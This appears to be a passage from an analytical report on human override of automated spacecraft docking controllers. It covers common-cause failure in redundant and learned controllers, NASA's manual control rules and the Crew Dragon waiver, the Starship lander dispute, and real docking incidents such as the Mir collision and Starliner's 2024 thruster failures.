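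How to mitigate an error depends on the time available. Suppose a faulty controller starts accelerating a capsule towards the station at 0.02 metres per second squared, a value chosen for illustration. The results below leave out the small effects of orbital motion.

| Distance when the fault begins | Closing speed at that point | Time to impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 0.30 m/s | 134 s | 3.0 m/s |
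| 20 m | 0.07 m/s | 41 s | 0.9 m/s |
| 5 m | 0.07 m/s | 19 s | 0.5 m/s |

A person may have time to notice a failure, understand it and act when the capsule is 220 metres from the station. At five metres, the capsule must also have time to brake after the person reacts, so the response to a failure almost certainly has to be automatic.

A software error can make a spacecraft's mission fail even when the hardware works, as happened with Boeing's Starliner in December 2019. On its first flight, which carried no crew, the capsule read the mission clock from its rocket too early and set its own clock wrong by 11 hours. As a result, the guidance software could not time the burn that should have put Starliner into its planned orbit, and the thrusters fired far too much, using up much of the propellant (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The capsule did not reach the station and landed two days after launch.

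Spare computers running the same code would have read the same wrong time. The error also reduced the hardware's redundancy, because ten thrusters failed after the excessive firing. An analysis that treated software errors and thruster failures as unrelated would have missed this connection.

While Starliner was in orbit, engineers rechecked its code and found a second error. After the capsule separated from its service module for the return to Earth, the software would have fired the wrong thrusters on the module, which might have driven it back into the capsule. The engineers were able to send up a correction before the landing because the error was in a specific instruction, which they could find and replace in a few hours. A neural network would have had no such instruction, so they would probably have had to switch it off or restrict its use.

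NASA classed the flight as a "high-visibility close call". Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in 2026 that the investigations of Starliner's uncrewed flights had often stopped at the direct cause of a problem without pursuing the underlying causes. The clock error is easy to correct, but it is more useful to know why Boeing's tests had not exposed it before launch.

### Why three copies may be no safer than one

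A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several units at once. According to the human-rating standard, similar backups may not help if a system fails because of conditions its designers did not anticipate. Such conditions are also the main worry about neural networks, which can behave badly in situations their training did not include.

A simple formula, the beta-factor model, shows how much such failures matter:

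P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

- p is the probability that one unit fails during an approach.
- β is the share of those failures that come from a common cause and disable every unit together.
- n is the number of units.
- P is the probability that all of them fail.

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure. The second is the chance that every unit fails separately. If each unit fails once in a thousand approaches, so that p = 0.001, the results are these:

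| β | Two units | Three units | Ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

If three units each fail once in 1,000 approaches and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion approaches. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause common to all three, they fail together about once in 10,000 approaches, or 100,000 times as often, and adding more units barely reduces that rate. To keep the rate within twice one in a billion, common causes would have to account for no more than about one in a million of each unit's failures.

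For errors in the learned rule, three identical networks with identical inputs belong in the bottom row, with a β of 1. They still protect against a broken processor, for which β may be small, so it makes sense to use separate values of p and β for hardware failures and for wrong commands. Copies of a conventional program also share every bug, so Starliner's clock error would have had a β of 1 too.

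The formula understates the risk in one respect, because it counts the system as lost only when all the units fail. In a majority vote among three units, two wrong ones can outvote the correct one. Even with β at zero, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million, compared with one in a billion that all three fail.

### Programs and networks built separately

One response is to have different teams write different versions of the program, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the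 experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as independent failures would predict. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never discussed the work made mistakes in the same places.

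The published counts also allow an estimate of how much using different versions helped. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version on average. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Using different versions was therefore well worthwhile, but multiplying their failure rates together would have greatly overestimated their safety.

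Critics objected that students are not professional programmers and that a stricter development process would have removed many of the shared faults. Those objections may apply to the particular numbers, but the experiment tested the assumption of independence. Anyone who relies on that assumption for a spacecraft should have to show that it holds for the programs in question.

Neural networks from different organisations also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors,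 but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. If the finding also held for controllers, improving each network would lower p but might raise β.

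Neither result gives a value of β for docking. Language models answering exam questions are very different from small networks firing thrusters, and the 60 percent figure covers only cases where both models were wrong. To find β, engineers need to know how often a second network fails when the first one does.

They could measure that by running separately trained docking networks through the same simulated approaches and counting the joint failures. With p at 0.001 and β at 0.01, a joint failure would occur about once in 100,000 approaches, and a fast simulator could easily run enough approaches to measure that rate. But the networks would probably have been trained in the same simulator, or in simulators built on the same assumptions. If those simulators left out the glare of a low sun on the docking port, none of the networks would have trained on it, whatever their architecture or starting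 weights, and no number of simulated approaches would reveal the common cause. A backup with a written control law would at least avoid the shared training, although it could still receive bad data from the same camera.

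## The manual control rule and Crew Dragon's waiver

Astronauts also differ from the network they back up. They can see the docking port directly, and they did not learn to fly from its training data. But they can correct a controller's mistake only if their commands reach the thrusters without passing through the part of the system that made it. NASA's manual control rules mostly concern this route, and NASA let Crew Dragon fly without fully meeting them.

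### Choosing, overriding and flying

People use "human override" for several different powers, and a crew can have one without the others.

| Power | What the crew can do | Example during a docking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Pick one of the manoeuvres that the automation offers | Press "retreat" and let the computer back the capsule away |
| Overriding | Stop or reverse something the automation has decided | Cancel an automatic abort that a faulty sensor triggered |
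| Flying | Command the vehicle's motion directly | Push the capsule to the left until it lines up with the port |

The hold, continue and breakout commands that the station's crew can send to an arriving vehicle give them only the power to choose.

Rule 4.4.2 of NASA's human-rating standard requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as software that starts an abort, reconfigures the spacecraft or changes its mode. The requirement applies only where the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". This condition makes sense during launch. If a rocket is about to explode, the software has to start the abort because a person would be too slow, and pausing to hand over the controls could kill the crew.

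In a docking, the condition depends on how much time is left. Suppose again that a fault accelerates the capsule towards the station at 0.02 metres per second squared. The crew take over after T seconds, which stops the fault, and brake at the same rate. If the closing speed was v when the fault began, the capsule covers vT + 0.01T² metres before they act and (v + 0.02T)² / 0.04 metres while it brakes. Setting the total equal to the capsule's distance from the station when the fault began, and solving for T, gives the latest moment the crew can start braking and still stop in time.

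| Distance when the fault begins | Closing speed at that point | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 0.30 m/s | 90 s |
| 20 m | 0.07 m/s | 28 s |
| 5 m | 0.07 m/s | 12 s |

A programme could reasonably argue that handing control to the crew five metres from the docking port would itself be dangerous, in which case the rule would not require it. The crew's right to override is therefore weakest close to docking, where there is the least room to recover from a bad command. NASA lets each programme and its technical authorities decide how to apply the rule, and they record the decision in the vehicle's certification plan.

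Rule 4.5.1 is stricter. It requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude, which NASA defines as being able to produce any path or attitude that the vehicle's control system can reach. In its explanation of the rule, NASA says that limiting the crew to choices from the automated guidance is "not a valid implementation of manual control", so offering more choices would not satisfy the rule.

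The explanation also describes what would count as valid manual control. The automation can be divided into three jobs. Navigation works out where the capsule is and how fast it is moving. Guidance decides what path it should follow. Flight control fires the thrusters to keep it on that path. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and send commands directly to flight control. NASA considers an independent flight control system for the crew more robust because it would bypass failures in any of the three.

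An astronaut can fly a spacecraft directly without working every valve by hand. In a note to a related rule, NASA says an astronaut probably could not operate the individual valves that meter propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several of them together.

NASA makes an exception to the manual control rule for roughly the first 30 kilometres of a launch. During that stretch, a rocket must stay within tight limits or it may break up or overheat, and the crew usually know those limits only from the guidance software. NASA sees no benefit in letting the crew steer if they can only follow that software. The same reasoning could undermine the case for manual control in docking if the crew saw only the controller's own estimate of the spacecraft's position. NASA says the crew need tools such as displays, video, instruments and windows, and that engineers will verify these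 in a cockpit. With a learned controller, at least one of those tools should show the crew the docking port without relying on the network.

A network like the one Oestreich and colleagues trained takes in the capsule's position and motion and puts out thrust and torque, so it does the guidance and part of the flight control together instead of as separate jobs. The crew would have no separate guidance module to bypass, but their commands could replace the network's six output numbers, and ordinary software could turn either set into thruster firings. If a network operated the thruster valves directly, its designers would have to build a second system to carry out the crew's commands.

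### How pilots rate the controls

Rule 4.5.2 requires Level 1 handling qualities, the accepted standard for military aircraft in most situations, because manual controls offer little protection if they are too difficult to use. Handling qualities are the features of a vehicle that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can perform a task. Pilots rate them on the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. The scale runs from 1, for an excellent vehicle, to 10, for one the pilot cannot control.

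Engineers first define a task and two standards of performance. For a docking, they might describe contact within 5 centimetres of the centreline as desired and within 10 centimetres as adequate (the figures are only for illustration). The pilot flies the task, usually several times, and then answers up to three questions:

1. Could you keep control of the vehicle? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Could you achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
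3. Was the vehicle satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it was, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

Within each group, the rating depends mainly on how hard the pilot had to work to make up for the vehicle's faults. A pilot who touches within 5 centimetres with minimal extra effort gives the vehicle a 3. An equally accurate pilot who needs moderate effort gives it a 4, which puts it outside Level 1 (ratings 1 to 3). Effort counts because a pilot struggling to hold a line has less attention left for a warning light or a call from the ground.

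The controls that are easiest to fly depend most on the computer. In the simplest arrangement, pushing the control only fires thrusters. To move a capsule one metre sideways at 0.05 metres per second, with thrusters that accelerate it at 0.02 metres per second squared, the pilot pushes for 2.5 seconds, waits 17.5 seconds and pushes the other way for 2.5 seconds. If the second push is a quarter of a second short, the capsule keeps drifting at 5 millimetres per second. Over a five-minute final approach, that adds up to 1.5 metres, so the pilot has to keep correcting.

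Designers can make this much easier by letting the pilot set a speed. The capsule moves while the pilot holds the control, and the computer stops it when the pilot lets go. But the computer needs to know the capsule's velocity, so a navigation fault can impair the manual controls as well as the automatic ones. NASA's rule allows for this by requiring Level 1 only when no failure has degraded the flight control. According to its explanation, Level 2 (ratings 4 to 6) may be acceptable after such a failure or when the task is inherently difficult. A vehicle could therefore offer both kinds of manual control, with the simpler one as a fallback.

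To meet the rule with a learned controller, engineers would have to write software that steadies the capsule and carries out the crew's hand commands without the network, so that the crew has good handling. With a modest addition, this software could also fly a retreat automatically, which would help in the last few metres, where a person may be too slow.

A Level 1 rating on a healthy vehicle does not establish that a crew could recover from a controller's mistake. Testers could check this by starting each run after the network has made an error, with the capsule closing too fast or beginning to rotate, and asking the pilots to rate the recovery. They should also include pilots who are out of practice, because astronauts may have to supervise a docking long after their last simulator session. NASA's requirements for commercial crew vehicles provide for moving a capsule, with its whole crew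 aboard, from one docking port to another during a stay of about six months.

### Flying Dragon from a touchscreen

According to The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), SpaceX originally wanted Crew Dragon to have only touchscreens, with a limited set of flight commands, while NASA wanted something like the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped broker a compromise in which the crew would fly manually using controls on the touchscreens.

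NASA accepted Crew Dragon without a joystick but kept the pilot's ability to steer. Steering matters more under the standard's definition, because the rule does not specify a control device. A touchscreen could satisfy the rule if it commands motion in every direction, while a joystick that could only select from a menu would fail.

In 2020 SpaceX released a public web simulator of the docking display. One group of buttons controls pitch, yaw and roll, and another moves the capsule forwards, backwards, up, down and sideways. The display shows a view of the port along with the distance, closing speed and errors in position and attitude, so the pilot can compare the numbers with the picture.

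Behnken and Hurley tested Crew Dragon's manual controls twice in flight on Demo-2. They did the first test soon after launch, far from the station, and the second about 220 metres from it. At that distance, which is the distance of Waypoint 1, the crew would have time to recover from a small piloting error.

The tests are good evidence that a crew can steer a working Crew Dragon in orbit, including near the station. They are weaker evidence that a crew could rescue a faulty one, because the astronauts took over at a planned moment from automation that was working. The astronauts also did not fly the last 20 metres by hand, and by March 2026 no crew had flown the capsule manually until it touched the station.

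### Which failures the controls would survive

Whether the crew's controls would help after a failure depends on where their commands join the chain from sensors to thrusters. The table compares the three arrangements that NASA's standard discusses.

| What fails | A menu of automatic manoeuvres | Hand control through the normal flight control software | Hand control through an independent system |
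|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance picks a dangerous path | Helps only if the retreat does not use the same faulty guidance | Helps | Helps |
| Navigation gives the wrong position | Probably does not help | Helps if the crew can see the port and the controls do not rely on the bad estimate | Helps on the same conditions |
| Flight control fires the wrong thrusters | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |
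| All the main computers stop | Does not help | Does not help | Helps if it has its own computer or wiring |
| The crew's screens fail | Does not help | Does not help if the controls are on those screens | Helps if it has separate controls |
| Too few thrusters work | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help, unless it has its own thrusters |

Public descriptions of Crew Dragon suggest that its hand controls belong in the middle column. Touchscreen inputs go to software, and the capsule's four computers vote on every command before it reaches a thruster. The crew can therefore override the computers' choice of where to go, but they seem to need those computers to maneuver at all. SpaceX may have built in protections that it has not described, such as a simplified mode for hand flying, so this conclusion covers only the published design and does not show that the controls are inadequate.

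For a learned controller, the middle column would already be valuable. If the network produced the thrust commands and conventional software carried them out, the crew could bypass the network and keep everything else. This would protect them from wrong commands issued while the hardware was working properly, but not if the network also processed the camera images on their display. If it misidentified a reflection as the docking target, it could send wrong commands to the thrusters and also show misleading images to the crew who were supposed to notice the error.

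### What NASA waived

NASA's inspector general reported the waiver in IG-26-004, an audit of the agency's lunar lander contracts released on 10 March 2026. SpacePolicyOnline adds that SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before the company flew crews. Tribou's *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* mentions the waiver and the capsule's automatic dockings in the same sentence. Neither account says when or why NASA granted the waiver, or which phases of flight it covers.

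Tribou states two facts in one sentence without saying that one explains the other, so the sentence does not establish that the waiver covers docking. The Demo-2 tests also show that the crew have some manual control near the station.

The waiver could be narrower than "manual control" suggests. According to The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, the audit describes the requirement as covering all phases of flight. A capsule would then need a waiver even if its crew could steer it everywhere except during one part of the return to Earth, or if its hand controls worked in every phase but did not bypass enough of the automation. NASA also certified Crew Dragon against documents written for commercial vehicles, so the text it waived may differ from the general standard.

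This uncertainty affects how useful the case is as a precedent. If the waiver covers only the return to Earth, NASA never decided that a docking controller could do without a pilot. If it covers the last metres before contact, NASA did decide this, and its reasons are worth close study for anyone who wants to certify a learned docking controller.

The inspector general does point to one reason for treating Dragon differently. In an audit passage reproduced by The Silicon Graybeard, the inspector general warns that Starship, SpaceX's planned lunar lander, will carry its first crews with less "proven flight heritage" in its operating conditions than Dragon. On this account, NASA accepted Dragon's flight record in place of some human control. This reasoning is the auditor's, written years after Crew Dragon's certification, and NASA may have had other reasons as well.

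The original cargo Dragon visited the station about 20 times between 2012 and 2020, but it never docked. It flew itself to within about ten metres and stopped, and astronauts then caught it with the station's robotic arm. Those flights tested the rendezvous, much of the approach and the return to Earth. Crew Dragon had docked with the station on only two missions when NASA certified it. The cargo flights are therefore a stronger reason to waive manual control during the parts of a mission that the two vehicles share than during the final ten metres.

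A new learned controller would not have even Dragon's limited flight record. Its designers could follow SpaceX's approach and fly it first on uncrewed cargo ships, with conventional software ready to take over, though the people on the station would still need protection. But the resulting record would not carry over to a retrained network. At least for the first flights, the waiver supports giving the crew more control over a learned system than Dragon's crew have, because the record that might justify giving them less does not yet exist.

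### The dispute over Starship

NASA and SpaceX are having a similar argument about the lunar version of Starship, a 52-metre vehicle meant to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole. Like the designers of a learned controller, SpaceX wants to rely heavily on automation that has not yet done its intended job, although the dispute is not about neural networks.

NASA holds that the crew must be able to take control in every phase, including the landing. In support, the inspector general points out that the crews of all six Apollo landings used manual control, as The Space Review reports. That record does not show how good the automatic system was, because no crew let it finish a landing. The Apollo commanders also steered through a computer, which held the attitude they asked for and adjusted the engine to keep the rate of descent they had set. They controlled where to land without having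 to balance the vehicle on its engine.

SpaceX believes that its design meets the intent of the requirement. Accounts of the audit mention the disagreement but don't give the company's detailed reasons. The vehicle's size may favour automation, because the crew ride at the top of a building-sized lander, far from the ground they are trying to judge. Tribou reports that NASA wants the lander to tilt no more than 8 degrees after touchdown, in a region with some slopes of 20 degrees and rocks up to 20 metres across. A computer can measure and correct a small tilt faster than a person can. But the chance of an unexpected boulder is a good reason to have someone aboard who can choose another landing spot.

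The best design might therefore let the crew move the landing point while the computer keeps the vehicle upright. Whether that would satisfy rule 4.5.1 depends on how freely they could move it. Steering towards any site within reach, with the software only stabilising the vehicle, would be much closer to manual control than choosing from three approved sites offered by the software.

The form of the controls matters too. The Silicon Graybeard argues that a pilot should be able to use the controls without thinking in an emergency, but also that astronauts are unusually good at learning new ones and that touchscreens are fine as long as the screens work. Training may be a more practical obstacle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2025 that Starship's delays could leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train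 on its controls. The Space Review quotes the GAO's conclusion that this could make losing the crew during landing more likely. A manual control system could meet the rule and still be of little use if the crew have barely practised with it.

NASA has reason to insist on manual control even if the calculated risk looks acceptable, because the calculation might be wrong. New Space Economy's summary of the audit reports that current estimates put Starship within NASA's limit of a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations. According to the audit, though, the early Apollo and shuttle flights were riskier than NASA believed at the time, and the Starship estimates might contain the same kind of error.

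The two sides have been running short of time to settle this. SpaceX planned to hold the lander's critical design review, where engineers judge whether a detailed design is ready to build, in August 2026, according to New Space Economy. The inspector general warned that, without a solution before that review, NASA might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or face late and expensive changes. The auditors feared that SpaceX might then ask for a waiver to protect the schedule, a much worse reason than a long record of safe flights. They also reported that NASA's tracking of the problem showed "a worsening trend".

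SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA agreed to the inspector general's recommendation to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers. NASA staff have also been helping the companies design manual controls. Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, had not made its main decisions on manual control by the time of the audit.

In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about whether the crew could override the automation during descent. No settlement had become public by early December. According to Creech's *NASA’S Human Landing System*, NASA plans the first landing for early 2028, after a test in Earth orbit in 2027, but has not decided which lander will make it. Choosing Blue Origin's lander for that flight would give NASA and SpaceX more time but would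 not resolve their disagreement.

On 14 November 2026, SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage with the arms of its launch tower after 14 orbits of the Earth (Greenwood 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). On the same mission, the booster's guidance system detected that the booster was out of position for its own catch and diverted it towards the sea. These events are evidence that the automation can control a very large vehicle precisely and abort an attempt that has gone wrong. But the Moon has no atmosphere to slow the vehicle, no tower to catch it and no prepared ground. SpaceX must land a Starship there without a crew before it lands one with astronauts aboard, and that uncrewed flight will be the first direct test of the automation on the Moon, where a crew would have to rely on it.

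## When crews have had to take over a docking

To rescue a docking, a crew must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, decide to intervene, and then act, which requires working controls and recent practice in using them. Real dockings have gone wrong at each of these steps, and the worst accident happened while a cosmonaut was already steering.

### The collision with Mir

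On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed cargo ship, Progress M-34, toward a docking by remote control. He was doing this as a test, not because anything had failed. Progress normally docked with an automatic radar system called Kurs, which Russia had to buy from Ukraine, and the test was to see whether crews could dock without it. Tsibliyev sat inside Mir with two hand controllers and a television picture from a camera on the cargo ship. Cosmonauts still use this arrangement, called TORU, as the backup for automatic Progress dockings.

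An earlier test, in March, had failed when the television picture turned to static, and the cargo ship passed about 200 metres from the station. Engineers suspected that radio signals from Kurs had interfered with the picture, so the crew switched Kurs off for the June test. This left Tsibliyev without measurements of distance and closing speed, and he had to judge both from how large Mir looked on his screen against bright cloud. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, searched for the ship through the windows with a handheld laser rangefinder but did not see it until it was close.

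Closing speed is hard to judge from a picture at long range. The station's apparent size is roughly its real size divided by its distance, so at a steady closing speed the image grows each second by a fraction equal to speed divided by distance. At 3 metres per second, the image grows by 0.3 percent a second from a kilometre away, which is very hard to see. From 100 metres it grows by 3 percent a second, which is obvious, but the ship is then 33 seconds from impact. A vehicle braking at 0.02 metres per second squared, the illustrative figure used earlier for a capsule, needs 225 metres to stop from 3 metres per second.

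Tsibliyev braked too late. Progress hit a solar array and then the hull of the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second, and air began to leak out. Lazutkin and Foale disconnected the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed the module off. Everyone survived, but Mir lost nearly half its electrical power.

Russian officials at first blamed Tsibliyev. Stephen Ellis (2000), a human-factors researcher at NASA, gave a fuller explanation in *Collision in Space*, citing the difficulty of the visual task, the crew's fatigue and the time since Tsibliyev's last training. Tsibliyev had left Earth in February, more than four months before the collision. He had full authority over the ship and working hand controllers, but he lacked the information to use them well. A programme that gives a crew manual control but lets their distance and speed readings fail along with the automation leaves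 them in much the same position.

### A spacecraft that no one could stop

NASA's DART, an uncrewed spacecraft unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name, was built to demonstrate automatic rendezvous. In April 2005 it was supposed to spend 24 hours manoeuvring around a small communications satellite, MUBLCOM. After about 11 hours it ran short of propellant and began its planned retirement. Investigators later found that it had hit the satellite just under four minutes before the retirement began.

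NASA's 2006 public overview of the investigation traces the collision to bad navigation. DART's estimate of its position and speed drifted from its measurements until the software rejected the estimate and restarted it from the measurements. But its satellite navigation receiver had a velocity error of about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart reintroduced the error. The engineers knew about the error, but the correction never reached the flight software. DART used up its propellant by repeatedly firing its thrusters to adjust a course it had misjudged. It also narrowly missed the point where its video sensor would have started measuring the distance to the satellite.

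DART's collision-avoidance software relied on the same faulty navigation data. Just before the impact, the data showed DART 130 metres from the satellite and backing away at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually closing at 1.5 metres per second. The software did not act, and people on the ground could not step in because DART was not designed to receive commands in flight.

A person watching live video from DART would probably have seen the satellite getting larger, even though the navigation data was wrong. The case is therefore good evidence for having an independent view of the target and a way to stop the approach. It is weaker evidence for hand flying, since a command to retreat that didn't rely on that data might have been enough.

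### Starliner's approach in June 2024

On 6 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner lost the use of five of the small thrusters on its service module while carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. According to New Space Economy, the capsule's software detected low pressure in the combustion chambers and shut the thrusters off, because leftover propellant could otherwise build up and explode. The thrusters had overheated. Some of the oxidizer was boiling before it reached the combustion chamber, and swollen Teflon seals in the valves were blocking the flow.

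NASA published its investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the finding that Starliner could no longer move forward and could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again. The spacecraft's control of pitch and yaw was also degraded. Wilmore could not have completed the docking with the thrusters he had left, however well he flew.

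Controllers on the ground overrode the software's shutdown of five thrusters, test-fired them one at a time, and recovered four. New Space Economy reports that the four regained only part of their function, after cooling down, and that the fifth produced less than a tenth of its normal chamber pressure. In a 2025 interview with Eric Berger of Ars Technica, Wilmore recalled that controllers asked him to take his hands off the controls while they reset the thrusters.

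Meanwhile, the crew had to keep the capsule usable. They flew by hand for about an hour on the velocity axis, the line in front of the station where a capsule can hold its position with little fuel, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). They had spent about two hours on manual flying tests the day before, so the controls were familiar. The automatic system then docked the capsule, which had to be aligned within five degrees in attitude and about four inches in position. Wilmore said that the capsule "came right down the middle".

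It is harder to say whether the automation could have held the capsule just as well. The forum thread *Boeing Starliner* quotes the investigation report as crediting the crew and flight controllers jointly with preventing a possible loss of the crew. The thread also notes that NASA removed the diagrams a reader would need to judge the loss of control. The investigators did find that manual piloting did not specifically cause the thrusters to shut off, according to findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026).

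Wilmore was tempted to give Starliner's handling a 1, the best rating on the Cooper-Harper scale, which he had never given as a test pilot. Barber (2025) reports that Wilmore has also described a backup mode in which the hand controllers command the thrusters directly. This mode is close to independent flight control, which NASA considers the most robust kind of manual control. It might have helped if the flight software had been at fault, but it could not have made a blocked valve deliver oxidizer.

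Deciding what to do may have been the hardest step. The investigators concluded that backing away for a second attempt, or going straight home, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in more danger, even though backing away looks like the cautious choice. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter published by NASASpaceflight that "flight rules were appropriately challenged". So people on the ground and in the capsule questioned the prepared response, and they had time to do it. SpaceNews reported that Starliner docked more than an hour late. The crew and ground teams would not have had time for that discussion if the thrusters had failed five metres from the port.

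They also had to decide without fully understanding the fault. The computers commanded thruster pulses as short as five milliseconds, but the capsule sent down pressure readings much less often, so many pulses never appeared in the data. Engineers had mistaken similar shutdowns on Starliner's two earlier, uncrewed flights for sensor faults. Test-firing the thrusters was sensible because it showed which ones worked, even though engineers didn't yet know why the others had stopped.

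NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that the category covers losses of $2 million or more and unexpected departures from controlled flight. It reports that Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028.

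A learned controller flying Starliner would have had to handle a spacecraft that behaved differently from the one it trained on, first with five thrusters out and then with four of them back at reduced strength. Oestreich and colleagues' network has 13 inputs, none of which indicates which thrusters are working, so it could respond to a lost thruster only after the capsule had begun to move the wrong way.

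### Russian dockings finished by hand

On 22 March 2026, Russia launched the uncrewed cargo ship Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94. One of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold. NASA reported the fault on launch day and said cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov would fly the docking if the antenna stayed stuck. The Times of Central Asia's *Cargo Spacecraft Docks at Space Station After Baikonur Lift-Off* (2026) reports that attempts to fix the antenna during the two-day journey failed.

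Kud-Sverchkov and his crewmate Sergei Mikaev set up the TORU panel and completed a training session on it the day before the docking, according to NASA. The ship flew itself close to the station and stopped, and Kud-Sverchkov took over from there. www1.ru's *Progress MS-33 Truck Successfully Docked to the ISS Manually* (2026) gives the distance as about 180 metres. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) puts the docking at 9:40 a.m. US Eastern time, six minutes later than planned.

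The circumstances were almost the opposite of those in the Mir collision, although the cosmonaut used the same kind of equipment. The crew knew exactly what was broken and had two days to prepare. Everything else on the ship worked, and Kud-Sverchkov began from a standstill. Cosmonauts also practise such approaches regularly, the Russian space agency told Reuters (*Russian space craft antenna problem forces manual docking with ISS*, 2026). The docking is strong evidence that a trained person can do the steering, but it provides little evidence about whether a person would notice a fault unaided, because the antenna failure had already alerted the crew.

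Crews have also taken over at shorter notice, as in October 2021, when Anton Shkaplerov docked Soyuz MS-19 by hand after trouble with the automatic approach. An actor and a film director were aboard with him. He could see the station from his own spacecraft and did not need a radio link to steer.

In August 2019, the uncrewed Soyuz MS-14 could not lock on to its docking port because a Kurs amplifier on the station was faulty. Unlike Progress, it did not carry the TORU manual control system, so cosmonauts on the station could order it to back away but could not steer it in. Three crew members flew another Soyuz by hand to the port with the faulty equipment, which freed a working port. MS-14 docked there automatically three days after its first attempt. The recovery worked partly because the crew could fly the other Soyuz by hand and partly because the empty ship could back away safely and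 wait.

### How long a crew have at 20 metres

A capsule 20 metres from the port and closing at 0.1 metres per second is 200 seconds from contact. If its thrusters can decelerate it at 0.02 metres per second squared, it needs five seconds and 25 centimetres to stop, so the crew could wait 197 seconds before braking. That figure assumes the capsule keeps coasting straight towards the port at the same speed, in which case little is wrong with it, whereas a fault that calls for a takeover also shortens the time available.

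Suppose the controller begins to accelerate the capsule towards the station, and the crew must take over when the closing speed reaches 0.2 metres per second, twice the intended value. Taking over stops the unwanted acceleration. The table shows how long after the fault starts the speed reaches that limit, and the latest moment the crew can start braking and still stop in time.

| Distance when the fault begins | Unwanted acceleration | Speed reaches 0.2 m/s | Latest moment to start braking | Time between the two |
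|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.02 m/s² | 5 s | 27 s | 22 s |
| 20 m | 0.002 m/s² | 50 s | 93 s | 43 s |
| 5 m | 0.02 m/s² | 5 s | 11 s | 6 s |
| 5 m | 0.002 m/s² | Never | 33 s | None |

In the time shown in the last column, the crew must notice the number, understand it, decide what to do and reach for the controls. A crew that checks the speed only every ten seconds could lose nearly half of the 22 seconds in the first row before seeing anything unusual.

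In the last row, the capsule reaches the port after 37 seconds at 0.17 metres per second. That is much faster than intended but still below the limit, so a crew following the rule correctly would have done nothing. The limit has to tighten as the capsule gets closer, and it may be better to base it on the expected speed at each distance than on one speed for the whole approach.

Drivers of automated cars offer a rough idea of how long people take to assume control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, which would fit easily into the first row. But Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers in a simulator choose when to take over after a non-urgent request, and some took about 25 seconds.

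Neither result transfers directly to docking. Astronauts have far more training than ordinary drivers, and they would be watching the docking rather than reading a magazine. But most of the drivers got a signal to take over, and braking or grabbing a steering wheel is a familiar response. The studies mostly measure how long drivers took to decide and act. A crew with a controller that was failing without an alarm would first have to notice the problem.

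### What watching does to the watcher

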